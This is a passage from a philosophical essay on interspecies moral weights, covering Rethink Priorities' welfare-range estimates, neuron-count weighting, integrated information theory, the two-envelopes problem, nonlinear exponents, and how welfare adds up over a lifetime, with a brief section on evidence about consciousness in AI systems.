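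The probabilities of sentience started from estimates three researchers made in 2019. The program raised these estimates for species with more of the relevant traits than unconscious processes in humans have, and lowered them for species with fewer. An exponent of ¼ limited the size of this adjustment. Duffy calls the exponent somewhat arbitrary and says ½ or ⅙ would have been just as justified. The median probability was 0.904 for chickens, 0.327 for salmon and 0.039 for silkworms.

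The table shows the weights that Rethink Priorities published in 2023, which already include the probability of sentience. The means come from Duffy, whose medians differ slightly from the published ones.

| Human = 1 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.484 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.349 |
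| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.175 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.136 |
| Crayfish | 0 | 0.038 | 0.491 | 0.119 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.190 |
| Crabs | 0 | 0.023 | 0.414 | 0.093 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.044 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.018 |

With the median for chickens, 193 of our caged hens would cancel the human's welfare. With the 95th percentile, it would take only 74 hens, and with the 5th, it would take 32,000. The 32,000 figure comes almost entirely from the neuron model. Without that model, the 5th percentile would be 0.086, and about 744 hens would be enough.

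People usually quote the medians, but a system that maximises the expected value of W would use the means. The choice makes little difference for chickens, but for shrimp the mean is about six times the median, because a small chance of a very large weight raises the mean and hardly affects the median.

Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have larger welfare ranges than salmon, but left the figures alone because it had no principled way to correct them. It suspects that the low scores for fish mostly reflect a lack of research. It describes all the estimates as placeholders and has more confidence in some rough comparisons. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it gives a 65% chance that the ranges of pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are all within a factor of ten of the human range. It gives a 60% chance that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of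 the ranges of those four animals.

### From pleasure to preferences

The project's figures concern pleasure and pain, whereas m is about objectives. Rethink Priorities thinks that giving up hedonism might reduce the estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more. It imagines a man called Tim, who has friendship, love and knowledge but is being tortured. If his life is still going badly for him, then all those other goods together can't outweigh the worst pain, so they can't make the human range many times larger than pleasure and pain alone would.

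Some people don't share this judgement about Tim. Even if we accept it, the argument is about theories on which friendship and knowledge are good for us in addition to pleasure. A preference view instead measures how far Tim's preferences are satisfied, so its verdict depends on what he wants. He may want the torture to stop more than he wants everything else put together, or he may be enduring it to protect his children.

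How well the figures transfer therefore depends on how m is read. If pleasure is felt satisfaction, as Heathwood thinks, the project's estimates are close to the values needed for the felt reading. The joint reading also requires that what a being wants is actually the case. A human can care for decades about things far away, and nobody has estimated how much that widens the gap between a human and a hen. Any correction for this, such as dividing 0.332 by three to get 0.11, would be a guess.

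### What the book changed

The project became a book edited by Fischer, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which describes its results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method did not change. He stands by a modest summary of the findings, which is that many farmed animals can probably have pains that "aren't that much less intense" than ours. He also points out that differences in capacity for welfare are moral weights only under certain controversial assumptions.

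The book replaces the nine models with three. The simple additive model, which gets 60% of the weight, counts traits. The neurophysiological model, with 30%, combines an animal's total number of neurons, their density, and the number in regions that integrate the senses. The equality model, with 10%, gives all species the same welfare range. Philosophers take the possibility of equal ranges seriously. Faria (2024) says in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* that we must settle whether capacities differ between species before we can systematically assess how we treat animals.

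In the book, the mean weight is 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.27 for shrimp. The shrimp weight is almost nine times the 2023 median but only about 1.4 times the 2023 mean.

### Neuron counts

Many people would prefer to weight animals by neuron count instead of by traits. Neuron counts are available for almost any species and fit most people's sense of which animals matter more. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a chicken's weight would be about 1/390 of a human's. At that weight, it would take roughly 25,000 caged hens to cancel our human's welfare.

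Adam Shriver, who worked on the Moral Weight Project, argues that neuron counts should not be the only measure of moral weight. They are a poor guide even to how much information a brain can process, which also depends on the connections between neurons, the distances between them and how soon each can fire again. Birds, for example, have small neurons packed closely together because a heavy brain makes flying harder.

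More processing power also need not mean more intense feelings. Children do worse than adults on intelligence tests, but we don't conclude that they feel less pain. Intelligence might even reduce suffering, since a person at the dentist knows the pain will soon end and a dog at the vet does not. Evidence from human brains is mixed. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in one region, while others link more pain with less volume in areas involved in pain.

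Shriver accepts that any feeling requires some minimum number of neurons, and that other relevant abilities may require more. But bees, with about a million neurons, play and recognise by sight objects they have only touched, so he would rather test for the abilities directly and keep neuron counts as one measure among several. This seems right, though it leaves open how much weight neuron counts should get, and the difference between 214 hens and 25,000 could depend on that weight.

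### Brobin's criticisms and Fischer's replies

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, accepts Shriver's case and mostly criticizes the additive model. A species may score low only because few people have studied it. The model also records traits as present or absent when many come in degrees, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. With 5,000 traits instead of 48, humans and other cognitively sophisticated animals would probably outscore the rest by more. It is also unclear whether some of the traits increase the range at all, since anxiety, for example, might displace other feelings without making an animal's worst moments worse.

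His broader complaint is that the team had to rely on its own judgement to choose the models, traits, weights and probabilities of sentience, and that other experts might have chosen very differently. A logarithm or an exponential applied to the scores would also change the results a great deal. (In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo reported that a small power of neuron count fits the book's figures well.)

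Fischer agreed with all of these limitations the next day and added that correcting them would move the estimates in different directions. More research on fish and flies would probably raise their estimates, while scoring traits by degree would lower the estimates for some animals. Nobody knows what the net effect would be. He called them toy models that no one should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense only alongside a general argument that differences between species are probably small if hedonism is true, and a policy of not assuming differences that we can't justify. He also thinks we should have equally low confidence in the alternatives.

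The disagreement is therefore largely about what to believe before looking at the traits. If we start from equality and require evidence for every difference, a poorly understood animal will get a weight fairly close to a human's. Someone who starts from neuron counts would give the same animal a weight thousands of times lower, and could ask for evidence of every similarity. Starting from equality, as Fischer does, guards against a bias in our own favour, but not knowing the ratio between a shrimp's feelings and ours is not evidence that the ratio is close to 1.

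### Integrated information

Both starting points would matter less if physics or neuroscience supplied a direct measure of consciousness. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory offers one. It identifies how conscious a system is with a quantity called Φ. Roughly, you find Φ by considering every way of dividing the system into parts, picking the division that disrupts its cause-and-effect structure least, and measuring how much of that structure is lost. A pile of unconnected parts has a Φ of zero, because separating them loses nothing. The number of possible divisions grows so fast with the size of the system that nobody can compute Φ for a whole brain.

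In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that very simple devices can have an enormous Φ. The clearest example in his exchange with Tononi is a flat square grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Dividing a grid of n gates down the middle cuts about √n connections, or around 1,000 for a million gates, and Φ can grow at about the same rate. A large enough grid would therefore have a higher Φ than any human brain, although it does nothing we would call thinking or feeling.

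Aaronson took this as a refutation. Tononi accepted the result but denied that it was absurd. In his view, a theory of consciousness should start from the essential features of our own experience, even if its implications for machines are counterintuitive. He invited Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. The experience has hardly any content, but it is still an experience of extended space, and Tononi thinks grid-like areas of the brain may produce it. He also noted that intuitions about brains are unreliable, since people can lose the cerebellum and remain conscious even though it has far more neurons than the cerebral cortex.

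Aaronson replied that a theory has to agree with the clear cases, since they are how we know what the word "conscious" refers to. His argument seems hard to reject when the purpose is to set moral weights. If Φ can rank a grid of gates above a human, a ranking of hens and shrimp by Φ gives us little reason to change our minds about them. Even if Tononi is right about the grid, seeing a blank wall needn't feel good or bad. Φ would measure only the degree of consciousness, so we would still need the welfare range.

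### The two-envelopes problem

Averaging over uncertain ranges leads to a further difficulty, which Brian Tomasik described for moral weights. Suppose we think it equally likely that a hen's pain matters as much as a human's and that it matters one hundredth as much. Taking the human as the unit, the hen's expected weight is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

Now take the hen as the unit. A human then has a weight of either 1 or 100, and the expected value is

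0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5

This makes a hen worth 1 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.02 humans. Both calculations use the same beliefs about hens and humans, but if we can spare either three hens or one human from the same kind of pain, the first favours the hens by 1.515 to 1 and the second favours the human by 50.5 to 3.

The name comes from a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other, in which a similar calculation makes it seem worth swapping whichever envelope you hold. The problem arises because an average over hypotheses needs a unit that stays the same across them. Fixing the human at 1 treats the second hypothesis as a world where hens feel very little, whereas fixing the hen at 1 treats it as a world where humans feel a hundred times as much. Oesterheld's formula had the same weakness when there were two guesses about one pattern's goals.

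In 2024, Michael St. Jules proposed solving this by holding the value of human pain constant across the hypotheses while the hen's varies, which gives 0.505. He argued that we know our own pain directly and care about it whatever neuroscience finds about how it works, but we don't know how far other animals share the features that make it matter. The Moral Weight Project follows the same convention by setting the human range to 1 before averaging.

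St. Jules adds a qualification for cases with more than one human reference point. If pleasure and considered judgements both matter in humans, and we are unsure how much each matters, then using humans as the reference point doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other, and the same problem arises even within a single person. He expects animals to keep substantial weight in many of these cases too.

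His argument works best for people deciding what they themselves care about. An intelligent alien with the same evidence about both species could reason in the same way from its own pain, and it would give more weight to humans and less to its own kind than we would. That may be acceptable for two agents with different experiences, but it is more awkward for W, which was supposed to be impartial. It is also unclear whose pain an AI system should hold fixed if it has none of its own.

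### Evidence about AI systems

Language models are harder to assess than shrimp. Anxious behaviour in an animal is some evidence that it feels anxiety, but a model trained on millions of human descriptions of anxiety could produce convincing signs of it without feeling anything. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore recommend examining how systems work inside, using indicators derived from scientific theories of consciousness. According to one theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, so an AI system with a similar mechanism would have one indicator. A system with more indicators is more likely to be conscious, but the indicators don't prove that it is.

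The method assumes that performing the right computations could be enough for consciousness. This is false under integrated information theory, because Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, depends on the physical connections in the hardware. On that theory, ordinary digital computers have very little consciousness whatever program they run. Choosing this theory could therefore reduce a model's estimated probability of sentience to almost zero before anyone examines the model.

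In 2026 researchers at Rethink Priorities published the first results of their Digital Consciousness Model, which combines indicators from many competing theories of consciousness. They found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively. That evidence was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The assessment doesn't cover the much more capable models released since.

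In 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment on whether models can detect their own internal states. He inserted the pattern of activity that represents a concept into a Claude model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that a model's reports sometimes depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey did not take this result to show that the model feels anything, and a system could monitor its states without any of them being pleasant or unpleasant.

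None of this work estimates a welfare range. Fischer agrees that the conversation should move from sentience to welfare ranges, but he thinks the problem is "basically intractable given hedonism at this juncture". We have no reason to think that any state of an AI system is the same type of state as an animal's pain or pleasure, so we have nothing to compare. He thinks other theories of welfare make the problem more manageable. A preference view may be one of them, since researchers can observe what a model chooses. But the experiments on models' choices do not measure how much anything matters to a model on a scale that also applies to humans.

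To get s, we need a welfare range as well as a probability of sentience. Suppose we give a model a 5% chance of being sentient and, if it is, a 1% chance of having a welfare range 1,000 times the human one. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.5 to the model's expected weight, which is more than the book gives a chicken. If we change the 1% to 0.01%, it adds only 0.005, and nothing anyone knows about language models favours either percentage over the other.

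## The problem of nonlinear weights

Even with an agreed s for every being, we would still have to choose the weighting function. So far the hens and the human have mostly had linear weights. A simple family of alternatives is

f(s) = s^α

where α = 1 is linear weighting. When α is below 1, weight falls more slowly than sentience does, and when α is above 1, it falls faster. A human gets a weight of 1 whatever α is, so our human's contribution stays at 48. A caged hen contributes −0.75 × 0.3^α, so it takes 64 ÷ 0.3^α hens to cancel him exactly.

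| α | Hens that make the total negative, s = 0.3 | The same, with s as a fraction of human neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 117 | about 1,270 |
| 1 | 214 | about 25,000 |
| 2 | 712 | about 9.8 million |

Squaring s gives a tipping point of 712 hens, the same number as counting a hen's welfare range twice. With s = 0.3, α would have to be about 4.2 to move the tipping point to 10,000 hens. The exponent matters more when s is smaller, so a much smaller change in α is enough in the last column, where a hen's s is only about 1/390.

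The two columns also show that an exponent means nothing until we say what s measures. Suppose that weight is proportional to an animal's number of neurons, and that this number rises with the square root of the energy the animal uses. Then α is 1 if s measures neurons and 0.5 if s measures energy, although each animal's weight is the same either way.

If s is the welfare range, s times m is already an amount of welfare, so setting α to anything other than 1 makes a moral claim that a unit of welfare counts for more in some beings than in others. Kagan's view that moral status comes in degrees could justify an α above 1. If s is a proxy for the welfare range, such as brain size, the choice of α is mostly a factual claim about how much more beings with bigger brains can feel.

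### Soil animals and microbes

In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (October 2025), Vasco Grilo worked out what different exponents imply for most of the world's animals. For each of 15 populations, he multiplied together the number of animals, their welfare range and the average quality of their lives. He took the welfare range to be the animal's neuron count, as a fraction of a human's, raised to an exponent α.

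He estimates, for example, that the world's soil holds 4.89 × 10²⁰ nematodes, which are tiny worms with 240 neurons each, about 2.8 billionths as many as a human has. At α = 0.5, each worm gets a weight of about 0.00005. He guesses that a nematode's life is mildly bad, at −0.25 on a scale where a fully happy life is 1. The worms' total weighted welfare is then negative, and in magnitude about 900,000 times as large as humanity's.

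| Total welfare as a multiple of humanity's | α = 0.19 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | −52 | −2.48 | −0.04 |
| Wild birds, mammals and fish | −6,240 | −376 | −4 |
| Soil animals | −418 million | −977,000 | −72 |

The first two columns are Grilo's, and the third follows from his inputs. At α = 1, only the total number of neurons and the quality of life matter. Soil animals have 253 times as many neurons in total as humans, so humans have the largest total in absolute terms only from α = 1.25 upwards, not as soon as α exceeds 1.

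These figures come from one forum author, Grilo, and many of the inputs are guesses. The neuron counts for nematodes, mites and springtails come from the language model Gemini. The −0.25 is Grilo's guess, and changing it to 0.25 would change the soil animals' figure from −977,000 to 977,000. His scale also goes below −1, the minimum for m, so farmed shrimp get −8.77.

Grilo found that the lowest exponent, α = 0.188, explains 78.6% of the variance in the welfare ranges in Fischer's book. He fitted a line to the logarithms of welfare range and neuron count, and forced it through the human values. At that exponent, an animal needs about 209,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the welfare range. But the fit can't be more reliable than the book's estimates, which already rest partly on neuron counts. Grilo's best guess for the exponent is 0.5.

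In January 2026 he repeated the calculation with metabolic rate, the energy an organism uses at rest, in place of neurons. This let him include organisms without neurons. At exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the total for soil bacteria and archaea, another kind of microbe, is −64.2 billion, −389 and −0.00000236 times humanity's. For trees, which he assumes have mildly good lives, the total is 110, 34 and 10.6 times humanity's. A cow uses 3.7 times as much energy as a human, so it outweighs a human at every exponent above 0.

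He thinks exponents from 0.5 to 1.5 are all reasonable if this is the right kind of formula, which he isn't sure of. He uses energy because producing welfare requires it. A reader objected that metabolic rate may correlate with welfare only because animals that use more energy tend to have more neurons, in which case the formula can't be used to estimate the welfare of trees or bacteria. The objection seems right, since a correlation among animals with brains is poor evidence about organisms without them.

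His estimate for shrimp also changed, though no new experiment on shrimp prompted it. In October his best guess was α = 0.5, which gives a farmed shrimp a thousandth of a human's welfare range. In January he suggested that a millionth could be a much better guess, which corresponds to α = 1 for neurons.

### Dividing a fixed supply of resources

The exponent also determines which sizes of mind are worth making. Suppose there is a fixed supply, R, of whatever minds require, such as neurons, energy or computing power, in units where one human mind takes 1. If every mind has size r, there are R/r of them. If s is proportional to size, the total weight is

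(R/r) × r^α = R × r^(α−1)

With α below 1, this rises as r shrinks, so the smallest possible minds give the most weight. With α above 1, it rises with r, so it is best to put everything into one giant mind. With α = 1, r disappears and the total is R however we divide it. Here are three ways of using enough resources for 100 humans:

| Total weight | 10,000 minds of size 0.01 | 100 minds of size 1 | One mind of size 100 |
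|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| α = 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The derivation assumes that minds of every size are equally well satisfied and that a mind needs no resources beyond those that determine its size. If each mind also needs a fixed overhead, c, such as a body or a power supply, the total becomes R × r^α ÷ (r + c). For α below 1, the best size is then αc ÷ (1 − α), which equals c when α = 0.5. At α = 1 the neutrality between sizes disappears, because a single giant mind needs the overhead only once.

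A power function always favours either the smallest or the largest minds unless there is something like an overhead, but an S-shaped one favours a size in between. The S-shaped function rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off, so tiny minds count for almost nothing and giant ones for little more than large ones. For any f, dividing resources R among minds of size r gives a total weight of R × f(r)/r, so the best size is the one that maximises f(r)/r, the weight per unit of resource. On a graph of f, this is where a straight line from the origin touches the curve from above.

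For example, suppose f(r) = (1 + k²)r² ÷ (k² + r²), which gives a human a weight of 1 for any k. Then f(r)/r peaks at r = k. With k = 1, human-sized minds are the best use of resources, and it takes 388 caged hens to make our total negative. With k = 0.1, minds a tenth of that size are the best use of resources, and 71 hens are enough. Setting k to 1 in order to make human-sized minds ideal would be choosing the function for its answer.

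### Splitting and merging minds

It may seem arbitrary that repackaging the same resources should change how much they count for. We could require that splitting a being into two, or merging two into one, leaves the total weight unchanged:

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

Together with a weight of 1 for humans, this forces f to be linear:

1. Merging n beings of size a gives f(na) = n × f(a).
2. If each of them has size 1/n, they make up one human, so f(1/n) = 1/n. It follows that f(k/n) = k/n for every fraction.
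3. Weights are never negative, so adding b to a being can't lower its weight, and f never decreases.
4. Any s lies between fractions as close to it as we like, so f(s) must equal s.

Power functions with an exponent α other than 1 break the rule. Splitting a being in half multiplies the total weight by 2^(1−α), so the total rises by 41% at α = 0.5 and falls by half at α = 2.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the s of the parts adds up to the s of the whole. That is true if s measures the number of neurons, but probably false if it measures welfare range. People can live with one cerebral hemisphere removed, and we have no reason to think that their worst pain is only half as bad as other people's. If surgeons could keep both hemispheres alive in separate bodies, there might be two people who could each suffer about as much as the original. The total weight ought to rise in that case,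 because there would be more suffering to prevent.

So the splitting rule isn't a good reason for linear weights. If s is the welfare range and equal amounts of welfare count equally, we don't need the rule to justify them, since s × m is the welfare that W is supposed to add up. The nonlinearity then belongs in the factual relation between brain size and welfare range. That makes the ethics simpler, but it doesn't remove the resource result, which depends only on how much weight a unit of resource produces.

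### Duplicated brains

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether copying a brain in severe pain would create more pain. On the view he calls Duplication, two brains in identical states have two experiences. On the rival view, Unification, there is only one experience.

He argues for Duplication partly from its ethical consequences. If Unification were true, the fact that a person is in pain would not make it wrong to copy her brain. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, so Unification would imply that nobody could ever cause any pain. It would also be odd if a pinprick hurt only when no brain in a distant galaxy had ever been in exactly the same state.

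Duplication supports W's sum over beings, because each copy gets its full weight. It doesn't show that weight is linear in size, since adding a second brain also doubles the material. In a more relevant case from Bostrom, a computer made of copper wires runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, splitting the machine into two thinner computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because the two halves could then respond independently to different inputs.

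If the right program is enough for consciousness, as Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument, there are now two minds instead of one, though the amount of copper hasn't changed. Measured by copper, α is therefore 0, and the splitting rule fails. It would be wrong to give each thin computer half a mind's weight just because its wires are thinner.

He then supposes that the insulation leaks, or that the computer's parts are unreliable and happen to work correctly on one run. He sees no sharp point at which a second experience, or even the first, would appear. He concludes that there can be a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85. Someone with 0.3 units of a pain would not feel it any more faintly. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person is in pain than when two are.

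If s measured quantity in this sense, linear weighting would be correct almost by definition. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda leaves open whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness, and a difference in quantity would be one way to interpret that. But Bostrom finds it unclear whether animals, infants or people falling asleep have smaller quantities of experience, because their experiences also differ in quality, so his argument gives us no reason to set s at 0.3 for a hen.

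### Conscious subsystems within one brain

Weight could also be linear in brain size if large brains contain more subjects, even if none of those subjects feels more than a hen does. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine an argument for this:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. If a part would be conscious alone, it is also conscious within a larger conscious system.
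3. So some parts of a brain are conscious, whether or not the person can report their experiences.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block gives some support to the second premise. He imagined the people of China using radios to play the roles of neurons in a single brain. If the whole system were conscious, the people in it would still be conscious too. Block found the idea of a conscious China absurd, so he used it as an objection to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their roles in a larger system. Some philosophers accept that such a system would be conscious.

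If there is one subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain has about 400 times as many subjects as a chicken's. Even a small probability of this has a large effect on expected values. Fischer and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns each of the two premises a probability of 0.2, and so gives a 0.04 chance that both are true. She should expect a human brain to contain about 17 times as many subjects as a chicken's (0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1).

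The two-envelopes problem arises again here. The figure of 17 uses one subject as the unit. If we fix the human's total at 1, as the Moral Weight Project does, the chicken's expected weight is 0.04 × (1/400) + 0.96 × 1, or about 0.96, instead of 1/17. A count of subjects is a more natural unit than most, but the choice of unit still changes the answer by a factor of 16.

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules think the first premise is very unlikely. Much of its support comes from theories that identify which brain activity accompanies people's reports of consciousness, and these don't imply that the same activity would be conscious in a part that can't report anything. Functionalism also gives the premise little support. A human brain has about 420,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but a group of human neurons as numerous as a fly's evolved to do a small part of a bigger job, such as making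 vision sharper. There is no reason to expect that group to be wired like a fly's brain, which evolved to keep a whole fly alive.

They also point out that the argument may not favour humans. Theories on which small parts of brains are conscious tend to imply that small animals are conscious too. The average human body carries about two million mites, which together have about 1% as many neurons as the person's brain, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants. Someone could also hold the reverse theory, that small brains have the most intense feelings because they have no means of softening them. They therefore recommend not acting on the hypothesis for now.

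The philosopher Roelofs replied that the cerebral hemispheres are much better candidates for conscious subsystems than fly-sized clusters, because we know that one hemisphere can support consciousness alone. One extra subject per brain would hardly affect comparisons between species. Roelofs also sees no reason to assume, as the calculations do, that subsystems don't overlap. If they can overlap, there may be no definite number of them, which is a more serious problem for any attempt to count them.

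W sums over beings, so beings that overlap are a problem for it. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are joined at the head, and sensations seem to pass between their brains. When Krista ate ketchup, which she likes, Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue. Even if they share one sensation, it seems right to count its effect on each twin, since one enjoys it and the other doesn't. But if a brain and the same brain minus one cell are both conscious, counting their shared pain twice seems absurd. W has no rule for cases between these two.

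### Priority for the worse off

Giving priority to the worse off also makes W nonlinear, but in m, so it is independent of α. Someone could weight sentience linearly and still give priority to the worse off, or weight it nonlinearly without giving them priority.

One proposal on an online forum keeps the two apart by multiplying a being's level of well-being, h, by a separate term for the depth of its sentience. It measures how bad suffering is by |h|^(5/2). Easing someone's suffering from −0.9 to −0.8 then counts for

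(0.9^2.5 − 0.8^2.5) ÷ 0.1^2.5 ≈ 62

times as much as easing it from −0.1 to 0. The author chose this curve by trial and error, imagining which priorities people would accept if they did not know who they would be. The rule eliminates all suffering before it raises anyone's positive welfare, so our human's 48 could not compensate for even one caged hen.

Priority stays separate from α only if we apply the curve before multiplying by s. Compare a hen at −1 with a human at −0.3, when the hen's s is 0.3. Applied to each being's own level, the rule gives the hen 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and the human 0.3^2.5, or about 0.05, so the hen's suffering is about six times as bad. If we multiply first, both have −0.3 and the rule treats them alike. In general,

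(s × |m|)^p = s^p × |m|^p

so a curve with power p applied to the product also sets α to p. Someone who used 5/2 in this way, meaning only to help the worst off, would cut the hen's weight from 0.3 to about 0.05.

### What could settle the exponent

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, looks like an obvious source of evidence, since its best-known results are power laws. In experiments from the 1950s, S. S. Stevens found that the strongest electric shock could feel over 3,000 times as bad as the mildest. In later experiments with heat between 43 and 51°C, people judged the worst pain to be 4,000 to 25,000 times as intense as the mildest.

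Other studies start from people's ratings of their pain. In 1980 Wallenstein and colleagues compared patients' distress with eight verbal categories of pain, which ran up to "excruciating". A power of about 3 fitted pain after surgery, and about 2.1 fitted cancer pain. These exponents depend on numbering the categories from 1 to 8 as if they were evenly spaced. Adding another category between "moderate" and "strong" would have changed the exponents.

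Asking people to make trade-offs avoids some of this difficulty. In a study of women in labour, participants preferred two hours of pain at 5 out of 10 to one hour at 10, so an hour at 10 was more than twice as bad as an hour at 5. They still had to interpret the ratings for themselves, so the result may reflect how they use the numbers rather than how pain grows.

These exponents relate a stimulus or a rating to what one human feels, so none of them is α, which relates the size of a mind to how much it can feel. The results could help us measure m, or could indicate that brief agony makes up more of a life's suffering than its duration suggests. But finding that doubling a shock makes it feel eight times as bad to a person wouldn't tell us whether a being with twice as many neurons as a hen would feel the same shock more than the hen does.

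To estimate α directly, we would need to know how intensely beings of different sizes feel, which is what we wanted to use α to work out. Differences between humans don't help much, because each person rates pain relative to what she has felt herself. Splitting or copying digital minds wouldn't let us measure α either. In Bostrom's cases, a mind with less experience notices no difference, so it would give the same reports as before.

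We could choose α by its consequences instead, and reject any exponent that lets soil animals as a group outweigh humanity. On Grilo's figures, α would have to be at least 1.25. But the same exponent would favour a single giant mind over billions of humans, and a different guess about nematodes would change the cut-off.

We also can't simply average over the exponents we find plausible. Suppose we are 99% confident that α is 2 and give a 1% probability to 0.5. With the human weight fixed at 1, the soil animals' expected total on Grilo's figures is still about −9,770 times humanity's, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that α is 0.5. To make their total smaller in size than humanity's, we would have to put that chance at less than about one in a million. For minds with an s far above 1, such as the super-beneficiaries that some philosophers imagine, the highest exponent dominates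 the average instead of the lowest.

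## Adding up satisfaction over a lifetime

So far, a being's contribution to W has been its weight times its average match times the length of its life. Our human contributes 0.6 × 80 = 48 whether his match stays at 0.6, climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1, or falls steadily from 1 to 0.2.

This follows because the integral assumes that each moment has a level of welfare that depends only on that moment, and that the order of the moments doesn't affect the total. Philosophers call theories of this kind atomistic. Holists, such as Fletcher in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, think that how well a life goes depends on more than the sum of its moments.

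### Two lives with the same total

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One goes from a deprived childhood through years of setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs through a midlife of disasters to a miserable old age. We can suppose that every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the totals are equal. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better.

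The simplest way to get this result would be to multiply m by a factor that rises with age. Velleman thinks the good years' place in the life story matters, rather than the age at which they come. A politician offered ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, probably wouldn't mind which. He would care if he knew that the early success came before a collapse and the late one after a long climb. How the good years come about also matters. If his years of struggle end in an election victory, the victory makes them worthwhile. If he wins the lottery and retires instead, he may be just as well off from day to day, but the struggle was for nothing. A formula that uses only the levels and their dates would then give both lives the same total.

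Other holists, including Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm according to Fletcher, think that improvement is good in itself. On Glasgow's version, moving to a higher level is good for a person and moving to a lower one is bad, apart from the value of the levels themselves. We could add this to W, but if gains and losses count equally, the rises and falls within a life cancel out, and the adjustment depends only on the difference between the last level and the first. Fletcher instead proposes that a being's level at the end of its life counts for more than its level at any other point. That would matter a good deal for farmed hens, whose last hours usually include transport and slaughter.

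### Putting the past into the moment

Someone who still wants to judge a life by adding up how good its moments are can reply that the moments in the two lives were not equally good. Perhaps we imagine that the highs and lows of maturity are more extreme than those of childhood. Velleman doubts this, since people who prefer the improving life would more likely say they prefer it because it gets better.

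Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, give a more careful version of the reply. They divide a person's welfare at a moment into what is good about the moment on its own, in light of the past, and in light of what the person expects, or could expect, of the future. A Nobel Prize may bring its winner very little pleasure, but the fact that years of work led to it can raise the winner's welfare at every later moment. Welfare over a lifetime is then the sum of the welfare at each moment.

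This works, but perhaps too easily. Given any method of scoring a life up to a given time, we can define each moment's level as the change in the score at that moment, and the levels will add up to the score of the whole life. So the claim that welfare is a sum no longer rules out any method of scoring a life, and the hard question of what a redeemed struggle is worth has to be answered in defining m rather than in the integral.

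Dorsey (2015) goes further and argues that later events can change how good an earlier moment was. On this view, winning the Heisman Trophy, a famous college football prize, was worth less to O. J. Simpson at the time because of his disgrace years later. If that is right, nobody can calculate m for any year of a life until the life is over.

Velleman also argues that a cow's life has no total. He assumes that a cow can't think of herself as lasting through time, so she can't care about one sequence of moments more than another. If a thing can be good for a creature only when the creature is able to care about it, no sequence can be better for her than another, and her good and bad moments are "unavailable for addition". By this argument, our caged hen would have a match at each moment, but those matches couldn't be added to give −0.225.

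This is hard to accept, since it implies that a second day of pain doesn't make a cow's life any worse. Another reply doesn't depend on what cows understand. W adds up welfare across hens, though no hen cares about that total either. If one bad moment in each of two hens is worse than one bad moment in a single hen, it is hard to see why two bad moments in the same hen wouldn't also be worse than one.

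### When a satisfied desire counts

To integrate satisfaction over time, we have to assign a time to every benefit. This is easy when someone wants a thing at the time it happens, but people also have desires about the past and the future. Choo (2025) gives two examples in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*. Helen sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then, as in fact she did. Gary wanted to live in Japan when he was twenty-one, later lost interest, and at thirty had to move there for his job.

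| When the person benefits | Helen | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| When they have the desire | at 50 | at 21 |
| When the desired thing happens | at university | at 30 |
| At whichever time is later | at 50 | at 30 |
| At the two times taken together, but at neither alone | both times | both times |
| Only if the two times coincide | never | never |
| Choo's view | at 50 | never |

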